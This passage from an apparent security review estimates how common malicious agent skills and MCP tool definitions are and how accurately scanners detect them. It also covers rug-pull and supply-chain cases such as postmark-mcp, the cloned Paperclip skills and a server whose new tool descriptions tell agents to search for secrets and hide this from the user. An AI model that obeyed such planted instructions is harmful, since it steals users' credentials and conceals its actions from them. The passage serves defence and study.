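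The clean result on popular skills is also limited evidence that the scanner rarely flags harmless ones. A scanner that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless skills would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 100, and 3% is more than the whole rate for prompt injection on ClawHub. Popular skills are probably also tidier than other skills in a marketplace.

Snyk's figure for access keys and passwords left in skills is probably a simple mistake. The company's article gives 10.9%, the same as for suspicious downloads, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report 0.7% and count 34 skills, which is consistent only with the lower figure.

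### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, a month after the first study, Liu and colleagues returned to the same two registries, which by then listed 98,380 skills. They were looking for skills designed to do harm, so they treated suspicious text only as a reason to investigate further. They classified a skill as malicious if it showed at least one of six kinds of behavior, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its construction suggested intent rather than a bug.

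| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

To identify suspicious skills, the researchers searched scripts for 14 patterns and had a language model, GPT-5.2, read the instructions. They then ran all 4,287 suspicious skills in a sandbox, each in its own isolated container with fake login keys. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. The researchers started each skill through its documented commands and with requests that GPT-5.2 had written to suit its description, and ran it three to five times with different inputs. Each container had a limit of 60 seconds.

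The fake keys served only as bait, so there was no innocent explanation for a skill sending one to an outside server. Other warning signs were connections to undocumented addresses, disguised code that unpacked itself, and unexpected use of administrator rights. At least one of these appeared in 762 skills.

Two researchers then separately read the logs and code of all 762 skills, and confirmed a skill only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 unconfirmed skills were harmless security-related tools, such as password managers. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills after the team reported them, which supports the verdicts, although the maintainers might have removed skills to avoid a dispute.

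The 0.16% is a minimum, because the team did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and an attack that waits longer than a minute would have passed the sandbox test. The researchers also examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and classed 1.9% of them as real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. The same rate across all 4,130 would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the total to roughly 0.24%.

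They also report that 93.2% of the 413 skills contained dormant triggers, meaning code that had not activated within the minute. It seems unlikely that all of these triggers are attacks, because the researchers do not call the skills malicious and plenty of legitimate code runs only under certain conditions. But they don't explain what the triggers would do. If all of them were attacks, about 4% of all skills would be malicious, 25 times the published figure. The study therefore sets a firm lower bound on the share of malicious skills, but only a very loose upper bound.

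One of the 157 skills may be a researcher's test sample rather than a criminal's work. It adds only three lines to a legitimate skill and closely matches pptx_skill, the PowerPoint skill with the false backup step, which also looked like a test sample. The sandbox can show that a skill steals a file, but not whether its author meant to use it on anyone.

### Data theft and agent manipulation

The researchers divided most of the malicious skills into two types. The 110 they call Data Thieves (70.1%) download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. The 16 Agent Hijackers (10.2%) contain text meant to override the agent's instructions. One, an email skill, included instructions to copy every message to the attacker without telling the user. Another was presented as a tool for keeping AI systems truthful and included a statement that its own rules could not be bypassed.

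Only eight skills combined outside code with an attempt to override the agent's instructions. If the two techniques were unrelated, about 18 would have combined them by chance. The researchers infer that attackers use two distinct strategies, and that a scanner built to catch one will miss the other. For example, a program that monitors code will not flag an instruction to add a recipient to an email.

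But one actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%) and at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. Each of the 85 impersonated a different company's service, in fields ranging from finance to healthcare, and all shared 26 identical lines of text. In those lines, the attacker assured users that their credentials would never leave their control, but following the setup instructions installed a program from the attacker's server. The sharp division between the two types may therefore be due in large part to one attacker's template. Without that actor's skills, 72 malicious skills remain, or 0.07% of everything collected.

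The same caution applies to the study's finding that 84.2% of vulnerabilities (532 of 632) were in SKILL.md. The researchers counted each instance of an attack technique in a malicious skill as one vulnerability. Another 8.5% were in scripts and other executable code, and the rest were in settings files and elsewhere. The dominant actor's skills contained 370 of the 632, so the 84.2% figure largely describes how that actor worked.

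An attack in SKILL.md may be something other than prompt injection, such as a shell command that downloads malware. The most common technique was running code from outside, with 159 instances. Techniques that instruct or manipulate the agent made up 33.1% of the total, so they account for at most 209 of the 532 instances in SKILL.md. A scanner that reads only scripts would still miss most of the attacks, because few of them are in scripts.

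In 115 of the malicious skills, the researchers found abilities that nobody could have inferred from the description, most often a connection to an undocumented address. Only 15 contained obfuscated code, which conventional scanners search for. The researchers recommend comparing what a skill claims to do with what it does.

### Larger counts from security companies

ESET examined far more skills than any other group. Between March and May 2026, the number it had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. According to Help Net Security, the number of malicious skills it found rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the same period, and the number of suspicious ones from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* describes this as a significant rise, but the malicious share of scanned skills fell from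 about 1% to 0.33%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to 2.8%.

The share could have fallen even if skills became no safer, because ESET may have begun with sources where it expected trouble and then moved on to ordinary ones. Neither the rising count nor the falling share can show a trend when the collections are this different.

ESET's malicious category also includes skills that don't attack their users. According to Infosecurity Magazine, some are tools offered to criminals, who know what they are installing. Others are hard to classify even after a close look. ESET describes a group of supposed debugging helpers that tried to open reverse shells within the local network, which looked like someone's laboratory test, but the same skills also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of SSH keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

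The security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes them as fake utilities that installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and information stealers. The article doesn't give the number of skills scanned, so the share that were malicious can't be calculated. Other companies may have already counted some of the same skills.

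VirusTotal's collection contains 35,878 skills that had been submitted for analysis. People may submit a file because it already looks suspicious, so even an exact count of the malicious skills would not show what share of a marketplace is malicious. The collection is more useful for studying how attackers work, and VirusTotal used it to show that some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers.

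### MCP servers and custom GPTs

Researchers have measured MCP servers less thoroughly than skills. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. The vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the servers' code, which an honest developer can easily introduce. Honest tool descriptions also instruct the model, so a person still needs to judge whether a description that a scanner flags as poisoned was meant to do harm. The study predates most of the protocol's growth.

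Ox Security's figures are newer, from July to October 2026, but its percentages cover only the components it flagged. The 542,207 components in its data came from MCP servers, agent skills, and npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or when another program loaded them. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code in those ways, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

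These percentages are shares of what Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers or skills. If a scan of 10,000 MCP servers flagged 100, and 22 of those contained planted instructions, that would be 22% of the flagged servers but 0.22% of all servers scanned. If the scan had flagged 1,000, the same 22% would be 2.2% of all servers scanned. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many components Ox flagged, so the percentages can't show how common poisoned tools are.

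These figures show what kinds of attack appear among suspicious definitions. None of the flagged skills ran code at installation, probably because installing a skill usually means copying a folder. Ox's figures for skills therefore fit the pattern in the January study, where attackers relied mainly on SKILL.md. The magazine also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. This must mean 82% of the MCP servers already identified as malicious, since otherwise most MCP servers would be malicious.

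Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure. Outsiders can read the tool descriptions these servers send but can't inspect the code behind them. A scan of public repositories can't show that the publisher is running the same code.

Before skills existed, people shared agents called custom GPTs through OpenAI's GPT Store. Liu and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 custom GPTs, or 0.27%. This rate is close to the share of malicious skills in the January study but measures something different, because the violations included generating harmful content, which a user may have wanted, as well as leaking private information. Custom GPTs also run on OpenAI's servers, so a malicious one could not open files on the user's computer as a skill can.

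## Why do scans disagree, and how common are malicious definitions?

Marketplace scans give different results partly because they count different things, but scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues studied 238,180 skills and collected the verdicts that ClawHub and skills.sh show their users. They also ran a free scanner from Cisco and an analysis with the language model GPT-5.3 on skills from both sites. The tools flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of the skills they checked.

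| Scanner | Share flagged on ClawHub | Share flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | Not used |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.76% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.69% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.79% |

The highest and lowest figures come from different marketplaces, but scan results also differ widely within each one. On skills.sh, the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged about seven times as many skills as Socket.

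All five skills.sh tools checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but only one tool flagged 6,032 of those, and all five agreed on just 33. Cisco's scanner was a poor predictor of the GPT-5.3 analysis, which flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged and 27% of those on skills.sh as a whole.

Counting repositories instead of individual skills can inflate the result further, because a repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one marketplace scanner flagged 19.29% of skills on skills.sh. When they counted a repository as malicious if it held at least one flagged skill, the figure rose to 45.89%, and to 61.40% for repositories with heavily installed skills.

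### What each scanner examines

Two studies of ClawHub help explain the disagreement. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, June 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines over a skill's files. A static analyzer searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that expose passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared abilities.

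Of the skills, 52.8% had a flag from at least one of the three scanners, but only 468 (0.69%) had flags from all three. Among the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. The overlap is low partly because the static analyzer flagged only 4,434 skills, which limits how many all three could flag. But each pair of scanners also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa between 0.045 and 0.082 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

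ClawHub combines the scanners' results with other information, such as who published the skill, and gives each skill an overall verdict. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
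| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks. Antivirus engines check bundled code and recognize known malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power or don't match the skill's stated purpose. A skill can have unremarkable instructions but include a password stealer, or have risky instructions and no malicious code.

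The overall verdicts are not an independent test of this explanation, because a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced them after reading the three scanners' results. VirusTotal's flags therefore helped determine which skills ClawHub called malicious. Employees of NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation wrote the study, and both organizations have an interest in how their products appear. The low agreement among the scanners does not depend on the verdicts, though.

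A flag can be accurate without indicating an attack. For example, a skill called granola copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login session of an app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, while ClawHub rated it clean. Both results are reasonable because the skill has sensitive access but openly discloses how it uses that access. Even a malicious verdict doesn't always mean that a skill attacks its user. ClawHub rated a browser tool malicious because the tool promoted ways to bypass websites' bot checks.

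*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) reported similar disagreement on a copy of ClawHub from 22 June. All three of the site's scanners gave a clear result for 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148, and all three flagged 446. Most flags were only warnings. The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

Xiong and Zhang also compared the scanners with human judgment. Two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones raised a concern that a person should review. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy. The percentages are weighted to represent all 276.

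| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags the annotators agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% |

The annotators also had concerns about 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures don't measure how many attacks the scanners missed, because a concern could be about poor disclosure or weak safeguards rather than malice. The pool excluded any skill that had changed since March, so it may not represent the marketplace.

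### Why harmless skills cause alarms

Many useful skills do things that an attack would also do. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scanner found critical problems in 11 of the 163 skills in a library for researchers. Eight of the 11 named a password-like setting in their own header. The library's maintainers attribute such findings to a common false alarm, in which a skill reads its own access key to call its own service. They checked an earlier set of 33 critical findings and rejected them all, but they were judging their own work.

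*SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, but a manual check of the highest-scoring ones found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a system's defenses. The scan covered only each skill's SKILL.md file, so it could not find harmful code in separate scripts.

According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), detectors could avoid some false alarms by checking whether a risky operation serves the skill's purpose and whether a match is based on more than a keyword. The study also identifies two causes of missed attacks. Sometimes the detector doesn't identify the malicious content, and sometimes it reports the content but doesn't block the skill.

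Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the surrounding project makes a skill's purpose clearer. They started with 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high risk, where each case was a skill in a particular repository. They sampled 3,000 of the cases with usable repositories and could download 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with parts of the project's documentation and code, and the researchers added information such as the project's age and popularity.

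Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two scanners had already flagged all 2,887, so this rate does not apply to skills in general. If the same rate held for all 8,153 cases, about 42 would remain, or roughly 0.02% of the 238,180 skills. That would be a poor estimate of all malicious skills because it omits any that either tool missed.

It would also omit ClawHub, the target of the ClawHavoc campaign, because the skills there had no GitHub repository to compare them with. An attacker can also disguise a malicious skill by surrounding it with honest-looking documentation and code in its repository. The model received at most three of a project's other files, and only 100 lines of each.

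Two researchers checked the method by hand on 20 randomly chosen repositories and judged all 18 that were still available harmless. This supports the view that most flags were false, but the sample is too small to support a rate as low as 0.52%. Even if 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a sample of 18 would have contained no malicious ones about one time in 20.

### Why most flags can be wrong even when a scanner performs well

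A scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common malicious skills are as well as on the scanner. Suppose 160 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills are malicious, close to the rate implied by the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The other 99,840 are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are malicious skills.

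For the scanner's performance, the example uses a test from November 2026. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran Cisco's scanner without its optional language model on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. It caught 73 of the malicious ones, a recall of 91%, and wrongly flagged 33 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 55%. Precision follows from these rates:

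precision = (malicious share × recall) ÷ (malicious share × recall + harmless share × false-positive rate)

| On a marketplace of 100,000 skills | False-positive rate of 55% | False-positive rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged, out of 160 | 146 | 146 |
| Harmless skills flagged, out of 99,840 | 54,912 | 1,997 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 7% |

At the higher false-positive rate, a reviewer would have to check about 380 flagged skills to find one malicious skill. In the test, 69% of the flagged skills were malicious, but only because more than half of all the skills tested were malicious.

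A false-positive rate of 2% is realistic for some detectors, at least on test data. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector built on a small trained model, wrongly flagged 1.8% of 338 harmless skills. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes another detector, which runs each skill in a sandbox and has a false-positive rate near 2%. On the imagined marketplace, such tools would still produce about 14 false alarms for every real attack they caught. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15% for half the flags to be correct, if the detector caught 91% of attacks.

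The 55% false-positive rate may not apply to a real marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged only 14.04% of skills on skills.sh and 16.74% on ClawHub. The scanner's false-positive rate on either site could not have been much above 17%, because false alarms are only part of what it flagged. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 60 harmless skills the margin of error around 55% runs from about 42% to 67%.

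The choice of skills and the rule for counting flags are more likely explanations. Two-thirds of the harmless skills in the researchers' collection came from a curated list, and such skills may do more than the average marketplace listing and so trigger more alerts. Truong-Le and colleagues did not themselves check those skills for attacks, so some could be mislabeled as harmless. They also counted a skill as flagged after a single alert, while Holzbauer and colleagues may have used a stricter rule.

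Even with the marketplace figures, only about 1% of the scanner's flags would be correct if it flagged 14% of 100,000 skills and caught the same 146 malicious ones.

Much higher precision is possible. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that connects sensitive operations across a skill's instructions, code and settings before determining whether they form an attack. It flagged 620 skills in the Wild-Skills-150K collection. Two researchers confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, a precision of 65%. If the collection has about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the false-positive rate was about 0.15%. The detector's recall on this collection is unknown because nobody reviewed the skills it did not flag, and it may have achieved this precision by missing attacks.

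### Recall and false alarms on labelled benchmarks

A benchmark with labelled skills can measure both kinds of error. MalSkillBench contains malicious skills that Guo and colleagues generated and tested in a sandbox, as well as skills found in real marketplaces. The researchers ran 12 scanner configurations on its 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table shows seven of those configurations.

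| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Every scanner that caught more than 80% of the attacks also flagged at least 15% of the harmless skills, while the scanners with few false alarms missed most of the attacks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous signs scanners look for. A language model can connect a skill's instructions with its code, but installing a helper program or requesting a key may be a normal step or part of an attack. Scanners that flag only clear signs, such as a known malicious file, miss attacks written as ordinary instructions.

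Recall alone can make a useless detector look perfect. Attention Tracker, a general prompt-injection detector, caught every malicious skill in the benchmark because it flagged every skill, including all 4,000 harmless ones.

The choice of malicious skills also affects the ranking. VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the whole benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 skills that came from real marketplaces. Two accounts had published 81% of those, and most delivered malware through a fake setup step, which antivirus engines are good at recognizing. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly, though that group had only 33 skills. A test based on past attacks can therefore favor a scanner that is good at detecting one large campaign.

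Some newer detectors have a better reported balance between recall and false positives. Truong-Le and colleagues reached 85% recall with an 8% false-positive rate on their 140 skills by adding evidence from a sandbox and a larger language model. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports 95.05% recall and a 7.06% false-positive rate for its own scanner on another benchmark, SkillTrustBench. The scanner's precision was 96.95% on that benchmark but would be about 2% on the imagined marketplace with the same recall and false-positive rate, so precision on a benchmark is not a guide to precision in use.

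A detector can also perform much worse on skills from unfamiliar sources. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from several public datasets into a collection of 9,740. The researchers trained a simple word-based detector on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. The false-positive rate was 9.4% when the training and test skills came from the same sources, but rose to 62.4% when the test skills came from sources the detector had not seen. In that second test, the detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice. One source of harmless skills accounted for 293 of the 340 false alarms, so the rate depends heavily on which sources the researchers held back.

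On the same unfamiliar skills, Cisco's scanner had a false-positive rate of 1.1% but a recall of only 2.5%. The same scanner's figures in the November test were 91% and 55%. The results differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted only alerts of high or critical severity and gave the scanner only the skills' main instruction text. Recall and false-positive rates describe a scanner with particular settings on a particular collection, and either of the other two sets of results would change the example of 100,000 skills.

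Benchmark results may also overstate how well scanners work against careful attackers, since Help Net Security reports that disguised skills pass most install-time scanners.

### How many shared skills are malicious?

Raw flag rates are too unreliable to measure how common malicious skills are. Studies that confirmed by hand that skills were malicious, or separated malicious skills from merely suspicious ones, give much lower figures.

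| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Sandbox test and two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% | Two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | Automated ClawHub verdicts |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.33% | The company's own analysis |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
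| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audit of ClawHub during ClawHavoc |

The rates of malicious skills found in the four largest collections are fairly similar, even though the researchers used different methods. A defensible estimate is therefore that 0.15% to 0.35% of skills in large public collections were identifiably malicious in the first half of 2026. The two manually confirmed figures are the stronger evidence. The other two probably include some skills that do not attack their users, such as ClawHub's browser tool and the criminal tools in ESET's count.

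The agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because their collections overlap and the same campaign may appear in more than one count. Each study also counts listings rather than attackers, and one actor produced more than half of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

A single marketplace can temporarily fall far outside the range. Koi's 11.9% was probably close to ClawHub's true rate in early February, when the marketplace was small and the ClawHavoc uploads had just arrived. Averaging it with the other figures would make little sense, because it describes a few days on one site. Snyk's 1.9% comes from the same period.

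The lower end of the range is better established than the upper end. None of these studies examined every skill closely, and any count is most likely to miss skills with delayed or well-disguised attacks. Liu and colleagues found dormant code in so many suspicious skills that they could not rule out a malicious share of about 4%.

The range also doesn't measure a user's chance of installing something malicious, which depends on how often each skill is downloaded. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub skills accounted for 21.36% of downloads. If malicious skills are mostly obscure copies, the risk per download is lower than the malicious share of listings, but one popular malicious skill could make that risk much higher.

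The range applies only to skills. No comparable manually confirmed figure exists for MCP tool descriptions, plugins or subagent definitions. Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers, but they used automated analysis, so their figure is open to the same doubts as the flag rates for skills.

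## What if a definition changes after it has been approved?

Every count of malicious skills describes the files as they were when scanned, but an agent may later read a different version. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The technology writer Mello quotes the researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani as saying of this gap in MCP that "the approval references a definition that no longer exists."

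In April 2025, Invariant Labs described rug pulls, in which an MCP server changes a tool's description after it has been approved. A skill, a plugin or the code behind a tool can also change after approval.

### How a server replaces a description

Suppose a user connects to a server that formats text, then reads the tool's description and approves it. The server can return a different description the next time the client sends a `tools/list` request, and it can prompt that request by notifying the client of a change, as an older version of the specification shows (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The new description then enters the model's context under the name the user approved. Honest developers use the same process to add tools and correct mistakes.

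Since July 2026, a server may announce changes only to clients that have requested notices, according to the subscriptions page from Model Context Protocol (2026). Other clients still receive the new description when their stored copy expires and they fetch the list again. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another, but a malicious server can ignore that rule. None of the changes in the changelog requires a client to compare a new description with the approved one or ask the user to approve it again.

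Someone tried to exploit this within weeks. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. After some ordinary use, the server sent new descriptions that instructed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide the search from the user. Both sets of descriptions were in the server's code from the start, so the attacker didn't need to update anything. Fogel, of the security firm Pillar Security, confirmed the switch using harmless requests.

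The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub. On 10 August 2026, one account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of the requests would have added the server to a project's MCP settings. When Fogel reviewed them, four of the 23 were still open and no project had merged any through GitHub's merge function. Fogel does not name any victims.

### Who can change a stored definition

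Whether anyone can detect a change depends largely on where the definition is stored.

| Where it is stored | Examples | Who can change what users receive | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the marketplace | ClawHub, and npm for packages | The publisher, by uploading a new version | The marketplace, which receives each new version |
| In someone else's repository | skills.sh, SkillsDirectory | Anyone who can write to the repository or take over its address | Anyone who reads the repository's history, and the marketplace if it checks again |
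| On the publisher's own server | Remote MCP servers | The publisher, at any time | The client, if it keeps the old description, but outsiders can't see the code |

ClawHub can scan a new version before users get it, but this helps only if the scanner recognizes the problem. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that a harmless test skill passed every scanner the security firm AIR tried and, by the firm's own count, reached about 26,000 agents.

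Holzbauer and colleagues explain that skills.sh lists a skill after someone installs it with the site's command-line tool while usage reporting is on, so publishers don't upload anything. The tool downloads the files directly from GitHub, so whoever controls the repository can change what the next user receives without going through the marketplace. SkillsDirectory offers copies on its website, but its command-line tool also tries to download files from GitHub.

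An installed skill is a copy on the user's computer, so a change in the repository reaches the user only when they update or reinstall the skill. The publisher of a remote MCP server can change the server's code between two calls, without waiting for the user to update anything.

### postmark-mcp: a change in the code

The first known malicious MCP server outside a laboratory was postmark-mcp, which a developer published on npm in September 2025. The developer had copied the code of the official MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service. Koi found that 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that made the developer's address a hidden recipient of every email the agent sent.

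The agent called an email tool, the email went out, and the tool's code sent a copy elsewhere. The tool's description played no part, so there was no planted text for a model to resist. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public database OSV, also dates the malicious behavior to version 1.0.16.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package went online on 15 September and the malicious version followed on 17 September. Developers therefore had about two days to start trusting the harmless versions, although Koi portrays the package as a tool they had come to rely on every day. Many users may have installed the malicious version first, so for them nothing changed after approval.

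The number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but it assumed that 20% of a week's 1,500 downloads were in active use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not affect copies already installed.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

In July 2026, an attacker changed the text that agents read by altering a copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose repository includes a set of skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how the attacker copied the whole project to a GitHub organization with a similar name, then changed the copy once its skills were on skills.sh.

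| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the Paperclip project |
| 5 July | The skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker added a setup guide that instructed agents to download and run a program |
| 2 August | GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the repositories and listings |

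The program searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker. On the day of the change, the marketplace's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs for six of the cloned skills. By 2 August, the counters totaled more than 1.7 million, so most of the installs came after the skills turned malicious, although the early ones may have helped the skills look established.

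Zenity Labs says it does not know how many people were affected. Its figure of 1.7 million counts installs, so one person can add several by reinstalling a skill, and an automated job could add one each time it runs. Zenity Labs also added together the counts for six skills from the same repository, some of which were near 300,000. If everyone had installed all six, the total would represent about 280,000 installations of the set, by fewer people than that. Some installs came before the change, and an agent that never opened the setup guide would not have followed it.

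The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI that month. Other researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after the change. This is probably in part because PyPI receives every new release as a file that researchers can examine immediately, while the skills changed in a GitHub repository, under listings that already existed.

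### Repositories that a stranger could take over

Someone else can also take over a skill without its publisher's knowledge. When a GitHub user renames an account, links to the old address keep working. Another person can then register the old name and create a repository at that address, unless GitHub has retired the name because the repository had enough downloads. A marketplace that still points to the old address would send its users to the new owner's files.

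Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, that pointed to seven repositories open to such a takeover. The researchers registered the account names and have kept them reserved so that no attacker can use them. They checked only repositories with at least five stars because they could not automate the registration, so the true number may be higher.

Most of these skills had few users. On skills.sh, the median skill had 25 downloads and the most downloaded had 2,032. The researchers demonstrated a weakness but do not report that anyone had exploited it.

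### Pinning and renewed approval

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A client pins a definition by storing its hash at approval and refusing any version whose hash doesn't match. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first report on rug pulls. Trail of Bits offers a tool, mcp-context-protector, that records a server's descriptions on first use and blocks unauthorized changes. Under the July 2026 protocol, servers should return their tools in a consistent order. This makes comparisons slightly easier, because reordering the tools could change the hash of the whole list even if the tools themselves were the same.

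Pinning protects only what goes into the hash. When postmark-mcp's code changed, a hash of its tool descriptions would have stayed the same, but a hash of the whole package would have changed. For the Paperclip skills, the hash would have needed to cover the setup guide as well as SKILL.md. A client can hash a remote server's tool descriptions but not its code.

A hash also can't cover a page or program that the agent fetches while it works. The Paperclip setup guide had agents download the malicious program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace the program without changing the guide or its hash. Money-radar's publisher could change its product list in the same way.

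Clients need a way to accept changed definitions, because refusing every change would also block security fixes. Fogel recommends that clients show users any change to an approved tool's definition and require new approval before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. Showing only the altered sentences would help users judge whether the change is harmless, but users who see many such requests may approve them unread, as they often do with tool calls. A change in a remote server's code would not trigger a request if the description stayed the same.

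### Fixed copies and signatures

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep copies that nobody can alter and distribute those instead of pointing to outside repositories. Users would then receive the same files that the scanners examined, and taking over an abandoned repository would not affect those files. The attacker in the Paperclip case would have had to submit the setup guide as a new version, which the marketplace could have scanned.

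Snapshots can't prevent changes to code on a publisher's own server or to pages an agent fetches later. A snapshot of a malicious version also stays available until the marketplace removes it. Even then, users have to delete installed copies themselves, as TechRadar notes about the Paperclip campaign.

Signing helps establish who made a definition. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* describes a proposal called ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), which would require a new signed version for every change and renewed approval when the hashes differ. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026) proposes signatures for tool definitions and individual messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit, and its expiry date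 was 14 September 2026.

A signature would expose someone who took over a repository but didn't have the old owner's key. It would not have stopped the other attacks, because the attackers were the publishers and could have signed their own files. In Ox Security's data, investigators could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so a valid signature might come from someone nobody can identify.

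Even a signature from a trusted project proves only where a file came from. Trend Micro describes an attack in April 2026 on elementary-data, a software project on GitHub. The attackers triggered the project's own release system, which built a malicious package, signed it with a valid signature and published it on PyPI. The attacker in the Paperclip case likewise published one of the PyPI packages through OIDC, a login method that lets PyPI verify which project an upload comes from. That package contained a program for stealing credentials.

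### Definitions that were malicious from the start

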